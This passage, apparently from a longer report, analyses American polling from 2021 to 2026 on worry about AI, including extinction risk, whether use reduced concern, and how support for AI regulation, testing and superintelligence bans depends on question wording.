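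The audience was also unusual before the talk began. People who spend an evening at a talk about human extinction are more interested in the subject than most, and 93% of this audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Kestin and Soares list self-selection among the study's limits, and Soares had an obvious interest in the result. The study is decent evidence that people willing to hear the argument at length don't find it absurd, but it can't show how a random sample of Americans would react.

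Some critics of the pessimists worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that it doesn't.

### Whether the public found the idea absurd

People could still have hidden their opinions from pollsters. Some might have been too embarrassed to admit a fear that seemed eccentric, like the students in Yudkowsky's smoky room, and others might have claimed a fear they didn't have so as not to look naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents in April 2023 to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, because people who hide their own opinion may still be honest about how common they think it is.

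On average, respondents guessed that 18% of people held this view, and the median guess was 13%, while 9% said they held it themselves. A few people may therefore have been hiding their belief, though Rethink Priorities said respondents might just have been bad at guessing. Either way, respondents thought the fear was more common than they would have if it were taboo.

The claim that ordinary people would find extinction from AI absurd is therefore wrong, at least for Americans since 2023. Monmouth's earlier poll suggests it was already doubtful in 2015, when only 27% were not at all worried. People who worked on the problem may have believed the claim because hardly anyone raised the subject unprompted, and unfamiliarity is easy to mistake for ridicule. Tegmark complained mostly about mockery from researchers, politicians and the press, which polls of the general public don't measure.

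## Did worry about AI fall as people used it?

If Grady and Castro's tech panic cycle is right, worry about AI should have fallen as more Americans used it. Pew Research Center, Gallup and Quinnipiac University have each repeated questions in the same or nearly the same words, so their results can be compared with the growth in use.

### Worry from 2021 to 2026

In the longest series of polls, Pew has asked adults since November 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 9% are now more excited than concerned, half the 2021 share.

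Nearly all of the rise in concern came within eight months. The share was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52% by early August 2023. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, and changes that small could be sampling error. Pew changed the question once, before the jump. In 2021, respondents first read a description of AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew had dropped the description by December 2022, and the result moved by one point, so the new wording can't explain the later jump.

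The total stayed steady because large changes in two age groups roughly cancelled out. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which supports the optimists. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% to 55%, the first time a majority of them gave this answer.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University gave the optimists better evidence, at least for a while. Respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of both, or more good than harm. The share choosing more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, with most of the change among people over 30 (Gallup, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It was 31% again in May 2025, when Gallup (2025) concluded that Americans were becoming more comfortable with AI's overall impact as it became more common at home and at work. The share who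 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had also risen, from 21% in 2023 to 31%. These results were close to what Grady and Castro had predicted.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who saw more harm than good had risen eight points since 2025 to 39%, almost back to where it started. Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults in May 2026, and the 2025 survey had 3,007, so the rise is well outside the margin of error on the difference, which is about 2.4 points before weighting. The rise was largest among adults aged 18 to 29, from 36% to 47% in a year.

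The dip was probably real, because concern about the end of the human race also fell and recovered in YouGov's polls between 2023 and 2026. Pew's figure barely moved in those years, and the reason is unclear from the polls. Perhaps people came to think AI was doing less damage than they had feared, but still felt uneasy about having more of it in their daily lives.

The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Quinnipiac has only these two readings, which can't show whether worry dipped earlier. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, which suggests that much of the rise came from people who had not made up their minds. Converse's work on unsettled opinions gives a reason to be careful with such a change,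 since a recently formed answer may not last.

Both the Gallup and Quinnipiac rises came before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of July 2026, so that incident can't have caused them.

| Share of American adults (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, Pew Research Center | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
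| The same, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| AI does more harm than good, Gallup | – | – | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| The same, ages 18–29 | – | – | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life, Quinnipiac University Poll | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55 |

### The growth in use

Use of AI grew quickly over this period. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. By then 49% used some kind of chatbot, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used one every day.

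In 2026, Pew changed both questions from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted under the old wording but might not under the new, so the change probably didn't exaggerate the growth in use.

Quinnipiac's polls show the same trend. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%, but this is weaker evidence because the share who gave no answer also fell, from 11% to 4%.

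In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users must have found them helpful in this way. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and 16% expected a positive one. A person can be glad of a chatbot that drafts their letters and still worry about what AI will do to their child's first job.

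Greater use did not bring the decline in worry that Grady and Castro expected, but the polls don't show that use made people worried either. In Pew's series, concern rose 14 points when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. For use alone to explain that rise, more than three-quarters of those users would have had to become concerned because they had used it. After 2023 the number of users more than doubled, but overall concern stayed level.

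### Users and non-users

People who use AI are much more positive about it than people who don't. In Gallup's *AI*, a survey of American adults, 49% saw AI as the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% saw it as very different from earlier advances and a threat to humans and society. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% chose the first view, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup suggested that acceptance might grow as use expanded.

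Another result from the same survey casts doubt on this. 64% of respondents said they would avoid using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, so many non-users may have distrusted AI before they had a chance to try it.

The difference varies with the level of use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) divided 1,330 people into non-users, light users and heavy users, and found that 46% of non-users, 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer to one of its questions about AI. Non-users were far more likely to be unsure. Excluding unsure respondents, the negative shares were about 60%, 51% and 36%. This pattern could mean that people steadily become less worried as they use AI more, or that enthusiasts are more likely to become heavy users.

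Frequent use may also change which harms people expect. Gallup (2025), in a press release with the Telescope Foundation, reported that people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week were more positive than others about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment. They were more negative about its effect on the spread of misinformation, where 75% of them expected harm.

Changes among regular users over time are a better test. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March. About half used AI at least weekly, almost the same as a year earlier. As in the adult survey, frequent users felt better about it. Among daily users, 44% said AI made them excited and 18% said it made them angry, compared with 4% and 59% of those who never used it.

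But the daily users had become less enthusiastic too. The share who were excited had fallen by 18 points in a year, and the share who were hopeful by 11, although their anxiety and anger had not changed significantly. Use had hardly grown, so an influx of reluctant new users is unlikely to explain the fall. This is evidence against the idea that people keep warming to AI the longer they use it. It is weaker evidence about fear, because these users had mostly lost excitement.

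Gallup compared two samples and did not report following the same people, so some of those who used AI daily in 2026 may not have done so in 2025.

If using AI lowered a person's chance of being worried from 60% to 40%, 53% of the public would be worried when a third of adults used it, and 50% when half did. Chatbot use grew by about that much between the summer of 2024 and early 2026, while the share of adults Pew found to be concerned went from 51% to 52%. Either using AI calms people less than this, or something else worried them about as much as use calmed them. The expected drop is only about three points, so Pew's polls are still compatible with a modest calming effect.

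Young adults were probably also worried about work. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski said that AI's effect on the prospects of entry-level workers may be driving Gen Z's anger, and noted that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest. Other polls are consistent with his suggestion. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 81% of the youngest generation of adults expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest, even though the youngest said they knew far more about AI.

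### Whether AI is moving too fast

In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 6 in 10 registered voters thought AI was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it was too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll that May, 71% said AI was moving too fast.

The 11-point difference between the Fox News and YouGov results, four months apart, does not establish a rise because the two polls are not comparable. Fox News interviewed registered voters and asked about the use of AI in the United States, while YouGov used an opt-in panel and its own question. Other results from the same months don't form a trend either. Pew found in February that 63% of all adults said AI was advancing too quickly, and Blue Rose Research found 57% in March. Treated as one series, the four polls would show alarm about the pace rising in February, falling in March and rising sharply in May.

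Undecided respondents could account for much of the variation between the polls. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it, about the same share as in Blue Rose Research's poll. Excluding undecided respondents raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75% and Blue Rose Research's from 57% to 67%. It raises the Fox News figure only to about 62%, because nearly all of that poll's respondents took a position. The gaps between the polls therefore depend partly on which answers were offered, and only repeating one firm's question would show whether opinion about the pace has changed.

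All four polls do show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Quinnipiac asked a different question in March, whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 51% said it was, but people who welcomed the pace could also give that answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it.

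### Experts and people in other countries

AI experts are less concerned about AI than the public, as we would expect if familiarity reduces worry. Pew Research Center (2025) asked both groups the same questions. It found that 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public, and 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

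But people who feared AI were less likely to choose a career in it, and those who did choose one often earn their living from its success. Experts may also be right about daily life because they understand the technology better. The survey can't separate these explanations. An expert can also be excited about AI in daily life and still take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Many of the AI researchers in the survey that Tegmark cited took extinction seriously.

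In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of adults who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be excited, at 44% compared with 12%, so knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds. Only about one adult in seven claimed to know a great deal, which makes the figures for that group imprecise, and people are poor judges of their own expertise. But in Gallup's 2024 survey, people who called themselves more knowledgeable were generally less concerned.

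Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Half of US adults were more concerned than excited, compared with about a third in the median country and only 16% in South Korea.

This counts against any claim that alarm is the natural reaction to AI, since people in many countries have encountered the same products without becoming as worried. It doesn't show that familiarity made them calm, because countries also differ in how much people trust their governments, how secure their jobs are and how newspapers cover technology. A person who is more excited than concerned about AI in daily life might still support strict rules against the most dangerous kinds.

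### Jobs, schools, electricity and catastrophe

None of the three American series includes a question about catastrophe. Quinnipiac's question covers only a person's day-to-day life, which makes it the least informative about extinction. Pew's is also about daily life, although respondents may have larger dangers in mind. Gallup's question about harm and good lets respondents count any harm, from cheating on homework to the end of humanity, so its results don't show how many were thinking of either.

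Answers to narrower questions suggest that most people are thinking of ordinary harms, and jobs come up more than almost anything else. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 73% to 79% in Gallup's survey. In Quinnipiac's, the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Pew's figure rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

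People are much less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, less than half the share who expected fewer opportunities for people in general. The figure was 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025. This is Quinnipiac's only AI question with a 2023 figure, and it too dipped slightly before rising, though both changes are small enough that chance could have played a part.

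Worry about AI varies widely by subject. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped. On job creation, 56% said it hurt and 21% said it helped. On people's daily lives, the gap was only five points. A month earlier, Quinnipiac had found a 21-point gap, 55% to 34%, when it asked whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life. The difference may be partly because Fox News asked about AI's present effects and Quinnipiac asked about its future ones.

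Parents and teachers have a related concern about AI's effect on education. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in eleven months. Education was one of the few subjects on which opinion was already clearly negative in 2025. In Gallup's survey of people aged 14 to 29, eight in ten thought that using AI to finish tasks faster was likely to make learning harder in the future.

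Complaints about electricity are more recent and more local. In March, adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Quinnipiac asked the opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the three concerned catastrophe, so we can't tell from the answers how many opponents also saw the buildings as a step towards dangerous AI.

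Opinion of AI had not improved by October 2026. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57% of people in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Gallup's figure for harm, 39%, is lower partly because Gallup let people answer that the harm and the good were equal, and 52% did.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race remains the best repeated measure of worry about catastrophe. That worry is about as high now as in 2023, after the same dip and recovery as in Gallup's series. Both sets of answers could reflect one general feeling about AI that rises and falls with the news. If so, worry about extinction would be partly a by-product of worry about jobs, and a strong job market could lower it even if AI were no safer.

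### The tech panic cycle after three years

Worry about AI fell for a time in Gallup and YouGov polls, long enough to resemble the stage that Grady and Castro called Deflating Fears. It then rose by about as much as it had fallen, as more people than ever were using AI.

Concern could still follow the predicted cycle. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, so adoption isn't complete. The rise in 2026 might be one of the micropanics that Grady and Castro said would interrupt the decline. However, they expected scandals to cause these, and the summer's break-ins came too late to affect the Gallup and Quinnipiac surveys. Concern has also fallen steadily among people aged 50 to 64, and other groups could follow. Since the forecast has no time limit, a decline that began in 2028 or 2035 would also fit it.

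The reply about unfinished adoption is the easiest to check, because if it is right, concern should fall as the remaining half takes up AI. Adults under 30 are the hardest group for it to explain. They are among the heaviest users, but they have become more worried since 2024 in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. A defender would need to explain why familiarity has not yet reduced their concern, and say by what year it should.

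## Does support for regulation survive harder questions?

Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult US citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. A majority of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little. The research company SSRS conducted the interviews, mostly online, and the margin of error was ±3.5 points.

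The figure for independents is doubtful. The centre's later tables, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give 61% for the same survey, with no explanation of the difference. Only 162 respondents counted as independents, so both figures are rough.

This question is easy to answer because it doesn't describe any regulation. One person who said "too little" might want labels on AI-generated photographs, while another might want the government to shut down OpenAI. It also mentions no drawbacks, so the 65% doesn't show how many people would still want rules after hearing the case against them.

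### One survey, many wordings

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tried many wordings in one survey. It polled 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of ±4.2 points. It published the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) and its interpretation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

Support was highest on three agree/disagree items. In these, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. No more than 8% disagreed with any of these statements.

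The institute also asked eight other questions about government oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. In five of them, respondents had to choose between two approaches. In the other three, they read a proposal with an argument for and an argument against it, and said whether they supported it.

| Question | Drawback of oversight that it mentioned | For oversight | Against | Not sure |
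|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, or no regulation? | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Should the law require safety tests before release? | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Focus on safety review, or on helping companies develop AI quickly? | Falling behind foreign competitors, by implication | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| A review like the one for new drugs, or light-touch oversight? | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
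| Required review, or voluntary review? | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Should there be a formal review before release? | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards? | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Should government experts test models for national security risks? | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% | 18% |

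Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a poll reads out, explains only part of the gap between these results and the 86%. If 15% of people would agree with anything, and 65% of the rest really want an off switch, agreement would be about 70% (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.65). Acquiescence alone would raise 65% to 86% only if 60% of respondents agreed with anything.

The statements themselves probably explain more. An off switch sounds cheap and sensible, and the question left out who would build it, who would enforce it and what it would cost. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it specified no mechanism, and lists possibilities from controlling access to AI chips to cutting a data centre's power. The statement about Congress combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it, so people who accepted only one had no answer that matched their view. If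 the institute asked the questions in the order it published them, respondents had also read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before they reached the off switch.

In the forced-choice questions, the results depended on the alternative offered. The option that lost by 78% to 8% would have left AI developers with no new rules and made users responsible for any illegal activity. When the alternative was voluntary testing or standards written by the companies, which are much closer to existing practice, opposition to government oversight rose to between 22% and 24%.

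The AI Policy Institute claims that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question that got 78% support did not. Neither option mentioned a drawback of safety rules, while the rules were described as addressing bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Support was between 59% and 71% on the four questions that did mention red tape, slower innovation or too much government influence. Those figures are a better guide to how many people would support oversight during a political argument about it.

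The highest and lowest of those four results also differ in who would do the testing. Support was 71% for a bill requiring companies to test their own models and 59% for letting government experts test them. Most of the gap came from Democrats, whose support was 16 points lower for government testing, compared with 7 points among Republicans. Democrats may have been wary of testing by the Trump administration, which was in office in June 2026.

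### What other pollsters found

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in the same words to a similar population, and it says the results were close. This suggests that the institute's panel of volunteers wasn't badly unrepresentative overall, but repeating the same questions couldn't reveal bias in their wording. Polls by independent pollsters who wrote their own questions are a better check for that bias.

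The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) included the closest match to the question about government-led or company-led standards. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in Georgia between 7 and 15 October, and nearly seven in ten said that the American government should do more to regulate AI, rather than the companies regulating themselves. The institute had found 62% on its version. The newspaper's poll covered only one state and followed a summer of AI break-ins, so the two figures needn't match exactly, but they are close enough to suggest that the institute's wording didn't create its majority.

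Pew Research Center asked adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. In results published in April 2025, about six in ten chose not far enough. The share was 64% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Public Citizen is a campaign group that favours regulation and selected polls that support its case, but Pew does not campaign on the subject.

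Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator works mainly for progressive groups, so it isn't neutral, but its figure is almost the same as Annenberg's.

The institute's poll and Annenberg's differ on young adults. The institute found that only half of voters under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. When Annenberg repeated its question in June and July, 74% of adults under 30 said that the government had done too little, slightly more than the 70% of people aged 65 and over. The questions are different, but Annenberg's result is more credible because opt-in panels are known to measure young adults' views poorly.

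The polls also differ on how far apart the parties are. The AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences as negligible because Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on its main safety questions. But the gap was 24 points in Annenberg's spring survey and 21 points in Georgia. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast in an Associated Press-NORC poll of 24–28 September 2026.

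Both kinds of result may be accurate. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, which in 2026 meant judging Donald Trump's administration. Some Republicans who would like stricter rules may have been reluctant to say it had done too little. The institute mostly asked about proposals, which people can support without criticising the president. Its question about testing by government experts described work the federal government was already doing, and more Republicans than Democrats supported it (65% to 56%).

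Another survey found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. Its researchers report in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that party had no significant effect once they controlled for traits such as race, education, income and ideology. But ideology overlaps so much with party that controlling for it removes much of the difference between the parties. The raw 12-point gap is more informative, and it is smaller than the gap on many political issues.

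### Naming a cost

Critics of regulation usually warn that it will slow innovation or help China. The warning about innovation does not seem to persuade many people. According to Public Citizen, a Gallup poll published in September 2025 found that 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, thought the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup ran the poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants the United States to lead in AI and so had no obvious reason to want this answer. In a 2026 Fox News poll, voters also ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

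A more detailed question can increase opposition without reducing support. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Americans wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes that a more detailed version of the question found 72% and 15%. The extra information apparently led some undecided people to oppose slowing down.

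The argument about China has more effect, at least when a question is about restraining American companies. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards. Respondents read opponents' warning that such agreements could slow American progress while China developed AI without restrictions. The proposal was supported by 55% and opposed by 26%, the lowest support for any of the eight proposals that the survey presented with arguments on both sides. Republicans supported it by only 49% to 33%.

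Rivalry with China can also make restrictions more popular. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported limits on exporting AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Support therefore depends partly on whether a restriction seems to handicap the United States or its rivals.

An earlier question by the institute shows how wording can favor one side of this trade-off. In July 2024, 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents who wanted to stop terrorists had to choose it, whatever they thought about the race with China.

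An Associated Press-NORC poll used more neutral wording, asking how important several goals should be to the government (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The poll didn't make people choose between these goals, but the gap of about 30 points suggests that many would choose control if they had to.

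Pollsters have tested higher prices less than any other drawback of regulation. The AI Policy Institute mentioned "costly compliance requirements" for AI companies in a question about cybersecurity rules, and 70% still supported the rules. But none of its questions mentioned a cost to respondents themselves. Personal costs can matter a great deal, as they did when a Politico poll added a rise in energy bills to its question about a local data centre. Pollsters could test support for regulation harder than any of the questions above did by asking whether people would accept a more expensive chatbot, or the loss of the free version, in return for safety tests.

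Opponents of regulation have also polled the public on AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation, where Grady and Castro advised legislators to hold off on laws aimed at generative AI. In a February 2026 ITIF poll, about 79% of Americans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. These figures come from Public Citizen, which favours regulation. The poll found a large majority for human control even though a sceptic of new AI laws ran it, but opinions about weapons are weak evidence of what people want for companies that make chatbots.

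### Pausing or banning superintelligence

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across almost all intellectual tasks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated reasons for and against developing it. Of the respondents, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

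The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this combines 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The 34% could support the same kind of mandatory testing that the AI Policy Institute asked about.

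The Future of Life Institute published the poll alongside a statement it had organised calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. It includes the 16% whose position Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and about 11% who thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

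The same survey found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. But respondents could support several approaches at once. "Regulation like software" was the third most popular, although American software companies rarely need permission to release a product. Someone could support regulating AI both like medicines and like software, so the support for each approach overstates how many people would insist on it.

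In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In the poll, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

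The poll gave voters a yes-or-no choice on one bill. In June the AI Policy Institute had tested a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than existing ones against two alternatives. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety rules. So at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over safety rules, although some of them may have said they weren't sure.

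Denise, the invented school bus driver, might answer all these questions sincerely and give a campaign group a headline each time. She supports the Sanders bill because it sounds safer than what she sees on the news. She also prefers a ban to no rules at all. If a pollster offers her a third option, requiring companies to prove their systems are safe, she chooses it.

The 21% may be too low for a ban limited to superintelligence, because the institute's version would have stopped any system more powerful than those of June 2026, and the poll came before the Hugging Face break-in. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters Bryson Gillette polled at the end of September opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. The lower figure doesn't show that opposition had fallen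 from the 64% of a year earlier, because the question and the population were different. Voters who oppose companies building such AI may also still prefer strict rules to a ban.

The data centre questions show the same effect. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of respondents preferred no data centre at all to a local one with no AI rules. Opposition fell to 38% when the data centre's AI systems had to meet safety standards. Those standards included retraining for workers, so some of the 19-point drop may reflect concern about jobs rather than safety.

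### Testing, disclosure and liability

Of the specific measures, safety testing and review before release have the most consistent support. When questions included an argument against them, support ranged from 59% for the existing arrangement, in which government experts test models, to 71% for a law that would make companies test their models. People are less sure who should do the testing. A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% would support a federal agency to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen. In the 2025 Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. Navigator Research also found that people most trusted independent experts outside both the government and the industry.

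Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, drew a similar conclusion from a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. He said the public was wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without any constraints. This would explain why support for rules falls but doesn't disappear when a question mentions officials' power over companies.

Disclosure is popular too, though pollsters have mostly asked about narrow cases. In an August 2024 YouGov poll, 87% of voters supported requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of generative AI. Such a rule requires no sacrifice from voters and has little to do with catastrophe. A bill to protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks is more relevant, because it would help regulators learn about dangers that companies keep private. The AI Policy Institute found that 69% of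 respondents supported it and 14% opposed it after reading that it could lead to costly legal disputes and leaks of company secrets.

Liability means making companies pay for the harm their AI causes. The institute's survey had no separate question about it. Only 8% chose the option that made users responsible for all illegal activity, but that option also ruled out safety requirements, so the result doesn't show which part people disliked.

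People also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Half wanted to let states regulate it until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

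### The firmest part of the support

Annenberg's second survey, conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026, is a test of how settled these opinions are, because 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had also taken part in the spring. Opinion on regulation barely moved. The share who said that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, which shows that opinions about AI could change quickly.

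A stable total can hide people changing their minds in opposite directions, as the people without opinions did in Converse's interviews. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured how closely each person's answers matched across the two surveys, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for data centres. By comparison, the correlation is only 0.3 when 65% of people take the same side twice on an evenly divided question, as on Converse's typical one. Annenberg's respondents had only four months to change their minds, which helps explain their consistency. The centre published no correlation for the question on regulation. Still, the results suggest that many people have real opinions about AI.

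The firmest finding is that about six in ten Americans want binding rather than voluntary rules for AI companies. Pollsters with different interests found this majority, and it held up when respondents heard arguments about red tape and slower innovation. Agreement above 80% mostly reflects statements that are hard to oppose. Many people choose a ban only when the alternative is no regulation, and about a fifth to a third of the public seems to prefer a ban to strict rules. Nobody knows how much support would remain if rules raised consumer prices.

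Between 7 and 15 October 2026, 61% of Republican likely voters in Georgia told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's pollsters that the government should do more to regulate AI. Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation, and on 29 September he signed a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would police themselves. Republican support had looked most likely to collapse, since people often change their answers to match their party's leaders.

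## How AI ranks among the problems voters name

About six in ten Americans want binding rules for AI companies, but hardly any mention AI when Gallup asks what the country's most important problem is. Gallup has no category for AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in four of the ten monthly surveys from December 2025 to September 2026 and was under 0.5% in the other six.

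| Share naming each problem (%) | Technology | Unemployment or jobs | Cost of living | Immigration | War in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1 | – | – | 19 | under 0.5 |
| January 2026 | under 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
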